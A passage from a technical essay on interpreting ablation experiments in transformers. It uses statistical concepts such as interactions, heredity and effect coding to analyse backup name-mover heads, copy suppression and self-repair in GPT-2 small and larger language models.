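The choice of response can change the verdict even when the definition of a main effect is fixed. Suppose two heads each add 2 to the logit difference, and the rest of the network contributes −1. The logit difference is 3 with both heads, 1 with either one, and −1 with neither. The second difference is 0, so the heads do not interact when the response is the logit difference.

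Accuracy counts an answer as correct when the logit difference is positive, which turns these values into 1, 1, 1 and 0. The heads now look interchangeable, even though their effects on the logit difference add. If the rest of the network contributes −3, the logit differences are 1, −1, −1 and −3, and the accuracies are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so on this harder prompt both heads look necessary. Averaged over equal numbers of both prompts, accuracy is 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the interaction disappears. An interaction measured in accuracy may therefore reflect how hard the prompts are more than how the heads work together.

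Accuracy can also hide an interaction. If the logit differences are 6 with both heads, 1 with only A, −1 with only B and −1 with neither, the second difference is 5, but the accuracies are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which makes B look irrelevant.

Probabilities distort effects more smoothly. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They prefer the logit difference because components add their outputs to the residual stream, and the logit difference is nearly a linear function of that stream. It is a good default for studying heredity, since heads that contribute independently will show little interaction. It is still imperfect because normalisation rescales the stream and some components' outputs depend on what others have added to it.

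### Should heredity depend on the coding?

Statisticians debated a version of this problem long before anyone ablated a transformer. The interchangeable heads fit three equations equally well, depending on how one codes the factors:

- 1 − ab, where a and b are 1 for ablated and 0 for intact
- u + v − uv, where u and v are 1 for intact and 0 for ablated
- 3/4 + x/4 + y/4 − xy/4, where x and y are +1 for intact and −1 for ablated.

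The first has an interaction without main effects, while the other two have all three terms. Hao and Zhang (2014), in *A Note on High Dimensional Linear Regression with Interactions*, conclude that it is meaningless to ask whether a model satisfies heredity without specifying the coding.

There are two older arguments for always including the parents of an interaction, a rule the statistician John Nelder called marginality. Nelder argued that fitting a product of two variables without its parents forces the saddle point of the response surface to lie at the zero of both scales, and he saw no general reason to expect it there. Peixoto argued in 1990 that a well-formulated model should keep its form when someone shifts the scale of a variable. The model 1 − ab fails this test, because replacing a with 1 − u gives 1 − b + ub, which has a separate term in b.

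Nelder's argument is weaker for ablation because the zero isn't arbitrary. It represents the intact network, which training optimised. When two heads are perfectly redundant, the saddle point is exactly at that zero, because removing either head alone has no effect.

Hao and Zhang separate marginality, a rule about which models to fit, from heredity, an assumption about the system itself. Following marginality may add two unnecessary main effects to a model, but this does little harm, and the analyst can still find that they are zero. Heredity can do harm when an analyst uses it to decide which interactions to test. Hao and Zhang discuss an example from *Discussion of "Least angle regression" by Efron et al* (2004), in which the response depends on (X − 0.5)² and X is spread evenly between 0 and 1. X has no correlation with the response, so a search that screens for main effects first will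 discard X and never test the squared term.

They still consider strong heredity a mild assumption, because violating it requires a main effect of exactly zero, and such models take up no volume in the space of possible coefficients. The argument doesn't carry over easily to ablation studies, where "inactive" means that an effect is below a threshold. Models with small main effects and large interactions do take up volume, and training may favour them.

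Their own solution is to call a variable important if it has a main effect or takes part in any interaction. Heredity then holds by definition, whatever the coding. But this doesn't help a researcher choose which heads to ablate, because they would already need to know the interactions to decide which heads are important.

Other statisticians choose the coding to suit the question. *Optimal factorial designs for cDNA microarray experiments* (Banerjee and Mukerjee, 2007) compares the usual averaged effects with a baseline parametrisation, which measures every effect from a fixed reference setting. It recommends the baseline version when each factor has a natural null or control level, such as the current setting of a factory machine. Gender, for example, has no such level. By this criterion the intact network is a natural baseline, so leave-one-out effects are a legitimate choice and not just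 a crude substitute for averaged effects.

The choice of definition also affects which experiments to run. One of their examples compares leukaemic and non-leukaemic mouse cells at two times, using six slides that each compare two of the four combinations. Comparing every pair once is an excellent design for averaged effects. For baseline effects, a less symmetrical design with more slides for the reference combination estimates both main effects and the interaction more precisely.

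### The same distinction in genetics

Geneticists face the same choice when they combine mutations. Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan (2016), in *The Context-Dependence of Mutations*, show that biochemists usually measure effects from the unmutated "wild type", while other researchers average over genetic backgrounds. The paper compares the wild-type approach to a Taylor expansion around one point and the averaged approach to a Fourier expansion over the whole table.

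One of their data sets covers three mutations that affect how tightly a protein binds a small partner molecule. Starting from the wild type, a mutation in the partner changes the binding energy by 2.22 kilocalories per mole. After one of the protein's own mutations, the same partner mutation changes it by −1.54, and its average effect over all backgrounds is −0.41. The protein mutation has an effect of 2.05 from the wild type but 0.23 on average. The averaged second difference between the two mutations is −2.92. The textbook interaction is half of that, about −1.46, which is several times the size of either averaged main effect. This real system is therefore close to exclusive-or. With a threshold of 1, heredity would hold if main effects were measured from the wild type but fail if they were averaged over backgrounds.

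In a potassium channel with four mutations, the mean size of the averaged differences is 1.63 for single mutations, 1.98 for pairs, 1.79 for triples and 19.07 for all four. Poelwijk and colleagues conclude that the four-way term dominates. Dividing the differences for pairs, triples and all four by 2, 4 and 8 gives the textbook effects, which are 1.63, 0.99, 0.45 and 2.38. The four-way interaction is still larger than the typical main effect, but by a factor of about 1.5 instead of 12. The first three orders now follow hierarchy, which they did not before the division.

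Poelwijk and colleagues generally prefer averaged effects because they show how far a mutation's effect carries over to related proteins. But they warn against averaging over every possible combination of mutations, since most of those proteins probably wouldn't work. The same objection applies to averaging over every combination of ablated heads, which removes half the heads on average. One compromise they describe is to average only over variants with up to a fixed number of mutations. Doing the same with ablations would keep the network closer to normal, but a group of k interchangeable heads shows no main effects until the average includes settings with all k ablated.

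## Name movers and their backups in GPT-2 small

The claim that backup components break heredity goes back to one experiment on GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes one kind of sentence. They found the heads that write the answer and ablated all of them, but the model still answered almost as well as before.

### The task and the circuit

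The task is indirect object identification, which Chen and colleagues also used. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues built such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. On 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 between the two names and gave the right name the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time.

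One way to solve the task is to find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues identified 26 of the model's 144 heads that carry out a version of this procedure and sorted them into seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting both from zero.

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Signal at the second "John" that the name has occurred before |
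| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Use that copy to signal the same repetition |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
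| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over from the name movers when those are ablated |

With every other head ablated, the 26 heads reach 87 percent of the full model's logit difference. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backups or negative heads, comes within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference. So 9 percent of the heads are enough for this task. This is good evidence for factor sparsity, at least among heads, since the MLP blocks stayed intact.

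The paper also contains a small factorial experiment that supports hierarchy, although its factors are signals, not heads. The S-inhibition heads carry two signals about "John", the name itself and its position in the sentence. Wang and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which one or both signals pointed to the wrong name. The logit difference was 3.55 with both signals correct, 1.77 with only the name signal inverted, −0.99 with only the position signal inverted, and −3.16 with both inverted. The averaged main effects are about 4.7 for position and 2.0 for the name, and the textbook interaction is only −0.2.

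### Ablating the name movers

The backup experiment had four steps:

1. Measure each head's direct effect on the output. Wang and colleagues replaced the head's output with its value on a sentence with three unrelated names, but let the change reach the logits only directly or through MLP blocks. All other heads kept their original outputs, so none could compensate. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 had the largest positive effects.
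2. Ablate these three name movers together, replacing their outputs with averages over sentences that also had three unrelated names, and let all later components recompute.
3. Measure the logit difference again. It fell by only 5 percent, from 3.56 to about 3.4, although the three heads had seemed to be the main source of the answer.
4. Repeat step 1 with the name movers still ablated. Heads that had previously raised the logit difference only slightly were now the main contributors. Head 10.7, which had lowered it, now raised it.

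Wang and colleagues chose eight heads that had a direct effect of more than 2 percent after the ablation and did not belong to another class. They call this choice arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like the name movers. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one favours "John", and head 9.7 attends to the second "John" and writes against it.

The paper's appendix shows how much the backups contribute once the name movers are removed. Within the 26-head circuit, the logit difference without the name movers is 2.11. Removing six of the backups one after another lowers it to 1.88, 1.65, 1.49, 1.37, 0.95 and 0.81, a total drop of 1.30.

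A rough comparison suggests that the backups matter much less while the name movers are intact. The circuit without its two negative heads has a logit difference of 4.07. Removing all eight backups and three other heads as well leaves a 13-head circuit with a logit difference between 3.46 and 3.66, a drop of only about 0.4 to 0.6. This fits the idea that the backups and name movers are partly redundant.

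Two of the eight backups, heads 9.0 and 9.7, cannot be responding to the missing name movers. They are in the same layer as 9.6 and 9.9 and come before 10.0, so they receive the same input whether or not the name movers are ablated. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), which replaces 9.6 and 9.9 at graded strengths, excludes both heads for a related reason. The measured effects of 9.0 and 9.7 can still change because later MLP blocks and the final normalisation respond to the ablation.

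### Which cells of the table were measured

In factorial terms, the name movers can be one factor and a single backup the other. Wang and colleagues then measured all four cells, but with an important restriction on the second factor:

| Name movers | Backup's direct path to the output | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | 3.56 |
| intact | replaced | slightly lower |
| ablated | intact | about 3.4 |
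| ablated | replaced | lower by more than 2 percent |

When only a head's direct path is replaced, other heads cannot respond to the change as they can when the head is ablated. Measuring an ordinary interaction would require ablating the backups twice, once with the name movers intact and once with them ablated. Wang and colleagues removed whole classes of heads from the full model to check whether the circuit and the model lose the same amount, not to compute the interaction between name movers and backups.

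Even with this gap, the results limit what can be said about heredity. Suppose an effect counts as active when it exceeds 2 percent of the original logit difference. The name movers are active as a group, because ablating them lowers the logit difference by 5 percent. A backup whose effect in the intact model is below 2 percent is inactive, so strong heredity fails while weak heredity holds, as in the earlier example of a partial backup. At a threshold of 10 percent, the name movers are inactive too. Even weak heredity then fails if the backups' combined interaction with them exceeds 10 percent, which the figures from the circuit suggest it does.

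With averaged main effects, strong heredity could hold instead, provided that about half of a backup's contribution after the ablation exceeds the threshold.

These conclusions treat three name movers as one factor. The experiment therefore does not show whether a backup responds to the loss of head 9.9 alone or only when all three are missing. The second case would be a four-way interaction. Separating the two cases requires many more cells, and a later experiment covered all 1,024 combinations of ten heads from this circuit.

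Wang and colleagues' appendix does contain complete tables for two pairs of heads, though only within the circuit:

| Pair | Both intact | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads 4.11 and 2.2 | 2.62 | 2.28 | 1.75 | 1.31 |
| Negative heads 10.7 and 11.10 | 2.62 | 3.13 | 3.27 | 4.07 |

The effects of the previous token heads are nearly additive, with a second difference of −0.10. The negative heads have a second difference of 0.29, so removing both raises the logit difference by more than the two separate removals combined. But the value for the complete circuit is uncertain, since the appendix gives 2.62, whereas 87 percent of the full model's value is about 3.10. With 3.10, the second differences become 0.38 and 0.77, and removing head 11.10 alone changes the logit difference by only 0.03. The sign of the interaction between the previous token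 heads, and whether head 11.10 counts as active, therefore depend on which value is used for the complete circuit.

### A definition of the missing interaction

MacLeod and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues showed some interaction between the name movers and the backups but never explicitly measured it. They propose a general way to measure such interactions under resample ablation.

Let f(x, y) be the response when two components have values x and y, and let x₀ and y₀ be their values on the prompt of interest. Then f(x₀, y₀) is the sum of four parts: the average response over all prompts, what x₀ adds when y is averaged out, what y₀ adds when x is averaged out, and the remainder. The remainder is the interaction, which MacLeod and colleagues call a generalized Wick product.

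When f(x, y) = xy, the four parts are:

- average response: E[xy]
- x₀ alone: (x₀ − E[x]) E[y]
- y₀ alone: (y₀ − E[y]) E[x]
- interaction: (x₀ − E[x]) (y₀ − E[y]) − Cov(x, y)

The covariance appears because the components process the same prompt, so their values tend to vary together. Subtracting it leaves only the joint deviation on this prompt beyond the usual amount.

The decomposition reduces to the Fourier expansion when x and y are independent gates that are 0 or 1 with equal probability. For a pair in which both heads are needed, each of the four Fourier terms is 1/4 when both gates are 1, and the terms add up to the response of 1.

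The interaction in this decomposition always averages to zero over prompts, so it can't measure typical interaction. For that, MacLeod and colleagues define a generalized cumulant, which is the average response when x and y come from the same prompt minus the average when they come from two unrelated prompts. For f(x, y) = xy, it equals the covariance of x and y.

They interpret the backup experiment as a rough estimate of this quantity, which they say was large. The estimate is rough partly because the experiment used mean ablation for one group and resampling for the other. The generalized cumulant also measures something different from a factorial interaction. It is zero by definition if an experimenter sets two gates independently, however large the second difference is. It detects only interactions that matter given how the components' values vary together on real prompts.

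### Negative heads and copy suppression

The backups account for only part of the recovery. Some of it comes from the negative name movers, which lower the right answer's logit in the intact model. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads help the model hedge against confident mistakes. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found a more general mechanism, which works in three steps:

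1. Earlier components predict that a word already in the text will come next. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier occurrence of the predicted word.
3. It lowers that word's logit, which makes other words, such as "war", more likely.

To test how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything except these steps from its direct effect. The steps accounted for 76.9 percent of that effect, measured by how far the model's output distribution moved.

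In the indirect object task, the name movers predict "Mary", a word already in the sentence, and the negative heads suppress it. Ablating the name movers removes most of the prediction, so the negative heads have less to suppress and their negative contribution shrinks. This offsets part of the loss from ablating the name movers, even if no other head takes over their function.

McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference rose after the ablation, as a share of the total rise. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for 39 percent of the self-repair. Backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name while the name movers are predicting it and more once the name movers are ablated, and they raise the logit of whatever name they attend to.

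The negative heads have effects of their own in the intact model. If the name movers also count as active, the interactions behind 39 percent of the self-repair have two active parents and satisfy strong heredity. A search that keeps only heads with positive effects would still miss these interactions. Under Li's rule for the sign of interactions, a name mover and a backup are anti-synergistic, whereas a name mover and a negative head are synergistic if the negative head's averaged main effect is below zero.

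Copy suppression can also self-repair. When head 10.7 suppresses a word, it leaves less of the prediction for the later head 11.10 to suppress, so ablating 10.7 often makes 11.10 suppress more. This agrees with the positive second difference for the two negative heads, since each partly compensates when the other is removed.

Why training produces self-repair remains unclear. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, which trains a network to cope with missing parts. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression, though weaker, in the Pythia models, a family of open language models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for this part of self-repair. Their data do not show whether dropout is necessary for backup heads.

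### Screening again after ablation

Single ablations can miss backups, as they miss the interchangeable heads described earlier. They might also miss the name movers, because ablating all three lowers the logit difference by only 5 percent. Wang and colleagues found the name movers because their first screen measured direct effects and kept the other heads from compensating.

The second screen found the backups with 141 runs over the set of prompts, one for each head other than the three known name movers. Weak heredity would instead suggest testing all 426 pairs that contain a name mover, which would take about three times as many runs and could still miss a head that responds only when all three name movers are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* later turned the idea behind the second screen into a score for ranking possible backups.

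But this method reveals only heads that become important after the researcher ablates a particular group, and an ordinary initial screen to choose that group might miss a set of perfectly interchangeable heads. Measuring direct effects helps when the heads write the answer themselves, because it shows each head's contribution even if it is redundant. Heads earlier in the network, though, may have little direct effect on the output.

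Automated searches have a related problem. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC repeatedly on the indirect object task and compared the resulting circuits. At 5,000 edges, circuits found by noising alone differed from one another by about 127 more edges on average than circuits found by noising and denoising together. This is consistent with their two-head test, in which the search order determined which head ACDC found.

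The MLP blocks in GPT-2 small show how hard it is to interpret single ablations. Wang and colleagues found that ablating any one block after the first did little harm, but ablating all eleven later blocks lowered the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1. This drop could reflect massive redundancy among the blocks, or simply eleven additive losses of about 0.42 each.

To check whether they had missed other interactions, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and tested whether the two responded alike. A complete check of 26 heads would cover more than 67 million subsets, so they tested only some of them. Removing random subsets or whole classes gave small discrepancies, but a greedy search found sets with discrepancies of up to 3.09. These sets usually mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not explain them. Screening again after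 removing the name movers had therefore not found everything that could compensate for missing heads.

### The same task with different random seeds

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested every pair of heads in GPT-2 small on this task. The study matched each sentence with a donor sentence that repeats the other name, which reverses the correct answer. The researchers copied the outputs of a set of heads at the last token from the donor run into the original run, and counted a success when the model switched to the donor's answer.

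He and colleagues tested all 144 heads, all 10,296 pairs of heads, and all 16,384 subsets of the 14 heads with the largest individual effects, each on 2,048 pairs of sentences. No single head or pair succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, but a set of three heads did. Selecting the 14 by their individual effects could have excluded backups, but the test of pairs included every head.

The need for three heads does not imply a three-way interaction, because additive contributions to the logits can look like an interaction when measured by success, just as they can when measured by accuracy. The full table of subsets would allow a factorial analysis, but since its factors are swapped outputs and not ablations, it would measure how heads jointly redirect the answer, not how they compensate for ablated heads.

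He and colleagues also repeated the test on five models with the same architecture and training recipe but different random seeds. All five solved the task about as accurately as GPT-2 small, but in each, exactly one pair of heads was enough. In one model, the number of heads needed for a 95 percent success rate went from two to three and back to two during the second half of training, while accuracy hardly changed. So the roles of particular heads, and perhaps their interactions, can differ between models that perform the task equally well.

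## All 1,024 combinations of ten heads in GPT-2 small

A full factorial experiment on ten heads of the indirect object circuit needs only 1,024 settings. The team that developed Stochastic Hi-Fi, a method for measuring interactions, ran all of them on GPT-2 small in June 2026, in 21 minutes on a single CPU.

The ten heads were chosen in advance to cover five of the roles that Wang and colleagues identified: three name movers, four S-inhibition heads, and one each of the induction, duplicate token and previous token heads. None is a backup or negative name mover. Those heads apparently stayed intact throughout and could compensate whenever a name mover was missing, so the experiment can't show whether a backup responds to the loss of one name mover or only to the loss of all three.

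For each setting, the experimenters averaged the logit difference over 30 sentences that covered both orders of the two names. They used mean ablation, taking the averages from 30 other sentences that each had three unrelated names. The results varied little across five random draws of sentences.

### Gains, uniqueness, redundancy and synergy

Let f(C) be the average logit difference when the heads in C are intact and the rest of the ten are ablated. (The experimenters work with its negative, as a loss, but this changes none of the quantities below.) The gain from adding head i to the context C is

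g(i, C) = f(C with i) − f(C).

Each head has 512 contexts, ranging from none of the other nine heads to all nine. The experimenters summarise its 512 gains in three numbers:

- uniqueness = smallest gain
- redundancy = gain alone − smallest gain
- synergy = largest gain − gain alone.

"Alone" means with the other nine heads ablated. If either of two heads is enough for a task, each has a gain of 1 alone and 0 when the other is present, so redundancy is 1 and synergy is 0. If the task needs both heads, redundancy is 0 and synergy is 1. The split is adapted from *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (2024), where the gain is the drop in a regression's prediction error when a variable is added to the predictors.

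For a pair of heads, the experimenters compute the second difference in each of the 256 contexts formed by the other eight heads. The pair's synergy is the largest positive value, and its redundancy is the size of the most negative one. Because both are extremes, an interaction that appears in one context can score as high as one that appears in all 256. A factorial analysis would use the average. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) gives the formula for this average, which is known in game theory as the Banzhaf interaction index.

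### What the ten heads did

| Head | Role | Gain alone | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.05 | −0.27 | 0.53 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 0.15 | −1.21 | 0.19 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.24 | −0.25 | 0.78 |
| 7.3 | S-inhibition | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | 0.46 | 0.37 | 1.13 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.47 | 0.32 | 1.82 |
| 8.10 | S-inhibition | 0.42 | 0.27 | 1.27 |
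| 5.5 | Induction | 0.37 | 0.22 | 1.51 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.32 | 0.16 | 1.12 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.44 |

The next table averages the pair scores by role.

| Pair | Number of pairs | Synergy | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Induction and previous token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Two name movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
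| Duplicate token and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Name mover and S-inhibition | 12 | 0.203 | 0.166 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Duplicate token and induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |

The extremes fit the heads' roles. The S-inhibition heads pass on the induction head's signal, so each contributes more when the other is present. The duplicate token head supplies the same signal by another route, so it partly substitutes for the induction head.

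In the experimenters' own results, synergy exceeds redundancy both among the name movers and among the S-inhibition heads, although they had also predicted that heads with the same role would be mostly redundant and say this prediction held. The appendix gives 0.193 as the synergy minus redundancy of the strongest pair, heads 5.5 and 7.3, which is inconsistent with the average of 0.38 over the four pairs of that kind.

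Head 9.6 is the oddest of the ten. It never raises the logit difference by more than 0.19, and in at least one context it lowers the difference by 1.21. The experimenters explain this by calling the head a backup, but Wang and colleagues and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) both classify it as one of the three primary name movers. The intact backup heads could explain the small gains, but they are unlikely to explain a loss of 1.21.

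### Heredity among the ten

The experimenters emphasise heads 10.0, 9.9 and 4.11, which they describe as nearly invisible to single-head tests but active in combination. These heads don't necessarily violate heredity, because the single-head test measures the gain from a head on its own, not its leave-one-out effect. These measures can differ completely, as they do for two interchangeable heads.

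A name mover restored without any S-inhibition heads to steer it probably does little for the logit difference between the two names because it may copy either one. Head 10.0 does have a visible effect when restored alone. Its gain is slightly larger in magnitude than that of head 7.3 but has the opposite sign.

The smallest and largest gains allow a better test. A head's leave-one-out effect is one of its 512 gains and its averaged main effect is their mean, so both lie between these limits. For six heads (the four S-inhibition heads plus 5.5 and 3.0), even the smallest gain is above 0.13, so with a threshold of 0.1 they are active whether the effect is measured from the intact network, from the ablated one, or as an average. The highest synergy and the highest redundancy in the table both occur among these six heads, so both interactions satisfy strong heredity under all three definitions.

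The other four heads are harder to judge because their ranges include zero. For example, induction head 5.5 and previous token head 4.11 have a synergy of 0.282. Measured by gains alone, 5.5 is active and 4.11 is not, so the pair satisfies weak heredity but not strong heredity. By that measure, 9.9 and 4.11 are the only inactive heads, so theirs is the only one of the 45 pairs that could violate weak heredity.

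We can't tell from the published figures whether the name movers are active by leave-one-out effects or by averaged ones. Pairs of name movers have an average synergy of 0.272, so even weak heredity could fail for these pairs. The tables do not include averaged effects for single heads or pairs. The experimenters say they have released raw results for each draw of sentences, and anyone with the 1,024 values of f could calculate these averages in seconds.

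Sparsity can't be measured from ten heads chosen for their known roles. It requires a screen of the whole network, such as the one by Wang and colleagues. Their preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the model, also found a sparse set of heads that directly affect the logits.

### An extension to 26 heads

The experimenters also applied the method to 26 heads, 23 of which belong to Wang and colleagues' circuit. They could only sample the settings of these heads, so the reported extremes may not be the true ones. Synergy exceeded redundancy in 204 of the 325 pairs, compared with 35 of 45 in the ten-head experiment.

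The gains from heads acting alone changed a great deal between the two experiments. Head 8.6 went from 0.47 to 0.02, and head 9.9 from −0.05 to −0.53. The main difference is that "alone" now means without 25 other heads instead of nine. The change is also the best evidence that heads outside the chosen set stayed intact, because otherwise the two experiments would share a starting point. A researcher who screened heads by their gain alone would keep 8.6 in the first experiment and discard it in the second.

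This version includes both negative name movers and six heads labelled as backups. The table of role averages omits pairs of a name mover and a backup, which matter most for heredity. On its own, head 10.7 raises the logit difference by 1.05, but its gain ranges from −2.02 to 1.78 depending on which other heads are present. Copy suppression would explain this if the model tends to predict "John" when the rest of the circuit is missing, because the head suppresses whichever name the model is about to repeat. Since its gain can be positive or negative, its average main effect could be close to zero, as in exclusive-or, even though the head matters in most combinations.

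Pairs of a negative head and an S-inhibition head count as strongly redundant under the experimenters' rule, with redundancy exceeding synergy by 0.88 on average. This happens because the S-inhibition heads help the model predict "Mary", which gives the negative heads more to suppress, and not because either head can do the other's job. A negative second difference therefore doesn't by itself show that one head is a backup for the other.

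### Three-way exclusive-or

The experimenters also prove a theorem about interactions that pairwise scores cannot describe. It concerns three binary inputs and an output that is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. If the inputs are coded as +1 and −1, the output is a constant plus a single parity function of all three. The three-way interaction then accounts for all of the variance, and every main effect and two-way interaction is zero, so hierarchy and heredity both fail completely.

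The theorem concerns how the expected output changes when some inputs are known and the rest are random. With one or two known, the expected output is still 1/2. With all three known, it is 0 or 1, a change of c = ±1/2. By the theorem, some standard indices give each pair a score of zero, so a reader would miss the interaction. Others give each pair c/2, or ±1/4, so a reader would see three pairwise interactions instead of a single three-way one.

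An index's scores depend on its order, which is the size of the largest set of inputs it scores. When the Shapley-Taylor index scores triples, it gives each pair zero and the triple the full c. When it stops at pairs, it gives each pair c/3, as *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) shows with a similar three-way term. Under the same limit, the formula of Tsai and colleagues gives c/2 to each pair and −c/6 to each single input. The theorem's zero therefore applies only if the reader ignores the triple's score.

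Knowing or not knowing an input is also a kind of on and off setting, and in this form the verdict on heredity again depends on the starting point:

| Difference | None known at the start | Averaged | All known at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (one input) | 0 | c/4 | c |
| Second (two inputs) | 0 | c/2 | c |
| Third (all three) | c | c | c |

Only the first column violates heredity. The averaged column, when converted to textbook effects, is c/4 at every order, the same pattern that three interchangeable heads produce.

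The experimenters checked the theorem on small trained networks and report that their scores were 319 to 412 times larger than the standard indices. The theorem implies a ratio of only 2 for an index of ±1/4, since their synergy score is 1/2. The sign of the index depends on the output, so averaging it over inputs probably cancelled most of it.

### How much higher-order interaction the heads show

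Nothing close to three-way exclusive-or appeared among the ten heads. The evidence is in an appendix, in a statistic that the experimenters calculated for another purpose, to show that their sampling scheme is efficient. For each pair of heads, it compares two variances:

1. Hold the pair in one of its four settings and take the variance of the response over the 256 contexts. Add up the results for all four settings.
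2. Take the variance of the pair's second difference over the same contexts.
3. Divide the first number by the second.

If a network had only main effects and two-way interactions, the second difference would be the same in every context, and the ratio would be infinite. In a network trained on three-way exclusive-or, the ratio was about 0.87. Among the 45 pairs of heads, the lowest was 108 and the median was 886.

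These ratios limit the size of higher-order interactions, as the Fourier expansion shows. The variance in step 2 is 16 times the sum of the squared coefficients of all larger sets that contain the pair. The total in step 1 is at most four times the variance of the response. Those larger sets therefore account for at most 1/(4 × ratio) of the response variance, or 0.23 percent for a ratio of 108. Adding this limit over the 45 pairs counts every set of three or more heads at least three times, so higher-order interactions together account for at most 45 × 0.23 / 3, or about 3.5 percent.

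Some interactions involve three or more heads. If heads interacted only in pairs, a head's synergy would equal the sum of its pair synergies. For head 3.0, that sum is 1.44, but the head's synergy is 0.80.

Main effects and two-way interactions thus account for at least 96 percent of the variance. The tables don't show how this divides between the two, but main effects appear to be larger for the six consistently active heads. Head 5.5 has an averaged main effect of at least 0.22, while its textbook interactions with the four S-inhibition heads average at most 0.19, half the synergy score. For head 3.0, the main effect is at least 0.16 and the interactions average at most 0.13. The actual gaps are probably wider, because the main effects are averages of gains that often far exceed the minimum, while the interactions are averages of second differences that cannot exceed the maximum.

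## Self-repair in larger language models

The backup heads in GPT-2 small could be peculiar to one task in one small model. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for similar behaviour in a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters, built to Google DeepMind's Chinchilla design. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball".

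### Direct and total effects

For each layer, McGrath and colleagues measured two effects on the logit of the model's top answer. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to that logit while all other outputs stay fixed. The total effect is the change in the logit when they replace the layer's output with its value on another prompt and let all later layers recompute. The total effect of a single component is its leave-one-out effect.

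The direct effect was larger than the total effect for most prompts and layers. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct ones, since they work through later layers. Screening by either measure alone would therefore miss some important layers.

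To find out what offset the loss, McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time and measured how the direct effect of every later layer changed. In their examples, ablating one attention layer made a later one, layer 20, contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect. In the intact model, many late MLP layers lower the logit of the top answer, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure. After the ablation, these layers lowered it less.

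These changes are interactions between pairs of layers, measured only through the later layer's direct path. In the examples, the ablated attention layer interacted strongly with one later attention layer and weakly with the rest, which fits effect sparsity. The MLP response fits it less well because it was spread over many layers, and McGrath and colleagues call these examples largely anecdotal.

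Across all prompts, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit at middle layers. The compensation was most regular at layer 23, where a linear fit between direct effect and compensation explained 92 percent of the variance. Yet almost all the compensation for that layer came from MLP layers erasing less, not from other attention layers taking over.

A toy model from the same paper shows that this difference matters for heredity. A component x contributes 1 to the output, and a later component f responds to x. In the self-repair version, f contributes 0 while x is intact and 1 once x is removed. In the erasure version, f contributes −1 while x is intact and 0 once x is removed.

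| Version | Both intact | Only x | Only f | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-repair | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Erasure | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In both versions, ablating x alone changes nothing and the second difference is −1. The self-repair version has the same four responses as two interchangeable heads, so its leave-one-out effects violate even weak heredity. In the erasure version, ablating f raises the output from 0 to 1, so one parent is active and weak heredity holds. Much of the compensation in the Chinchilla model may therefore be compatible with weak heredity, if the erasing layers' own effects are large enough.

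The model in this experiment was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for a later attention layer to compensate. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components and so favor robustness.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Whole layers are large components, and factual recall is a narrow task. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads on text from The Pile, a large general collection. They used GPT-2 small and medium, several Pythia models and Llama-7B, with a million tokens for most of the models. They define self-repair as

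self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

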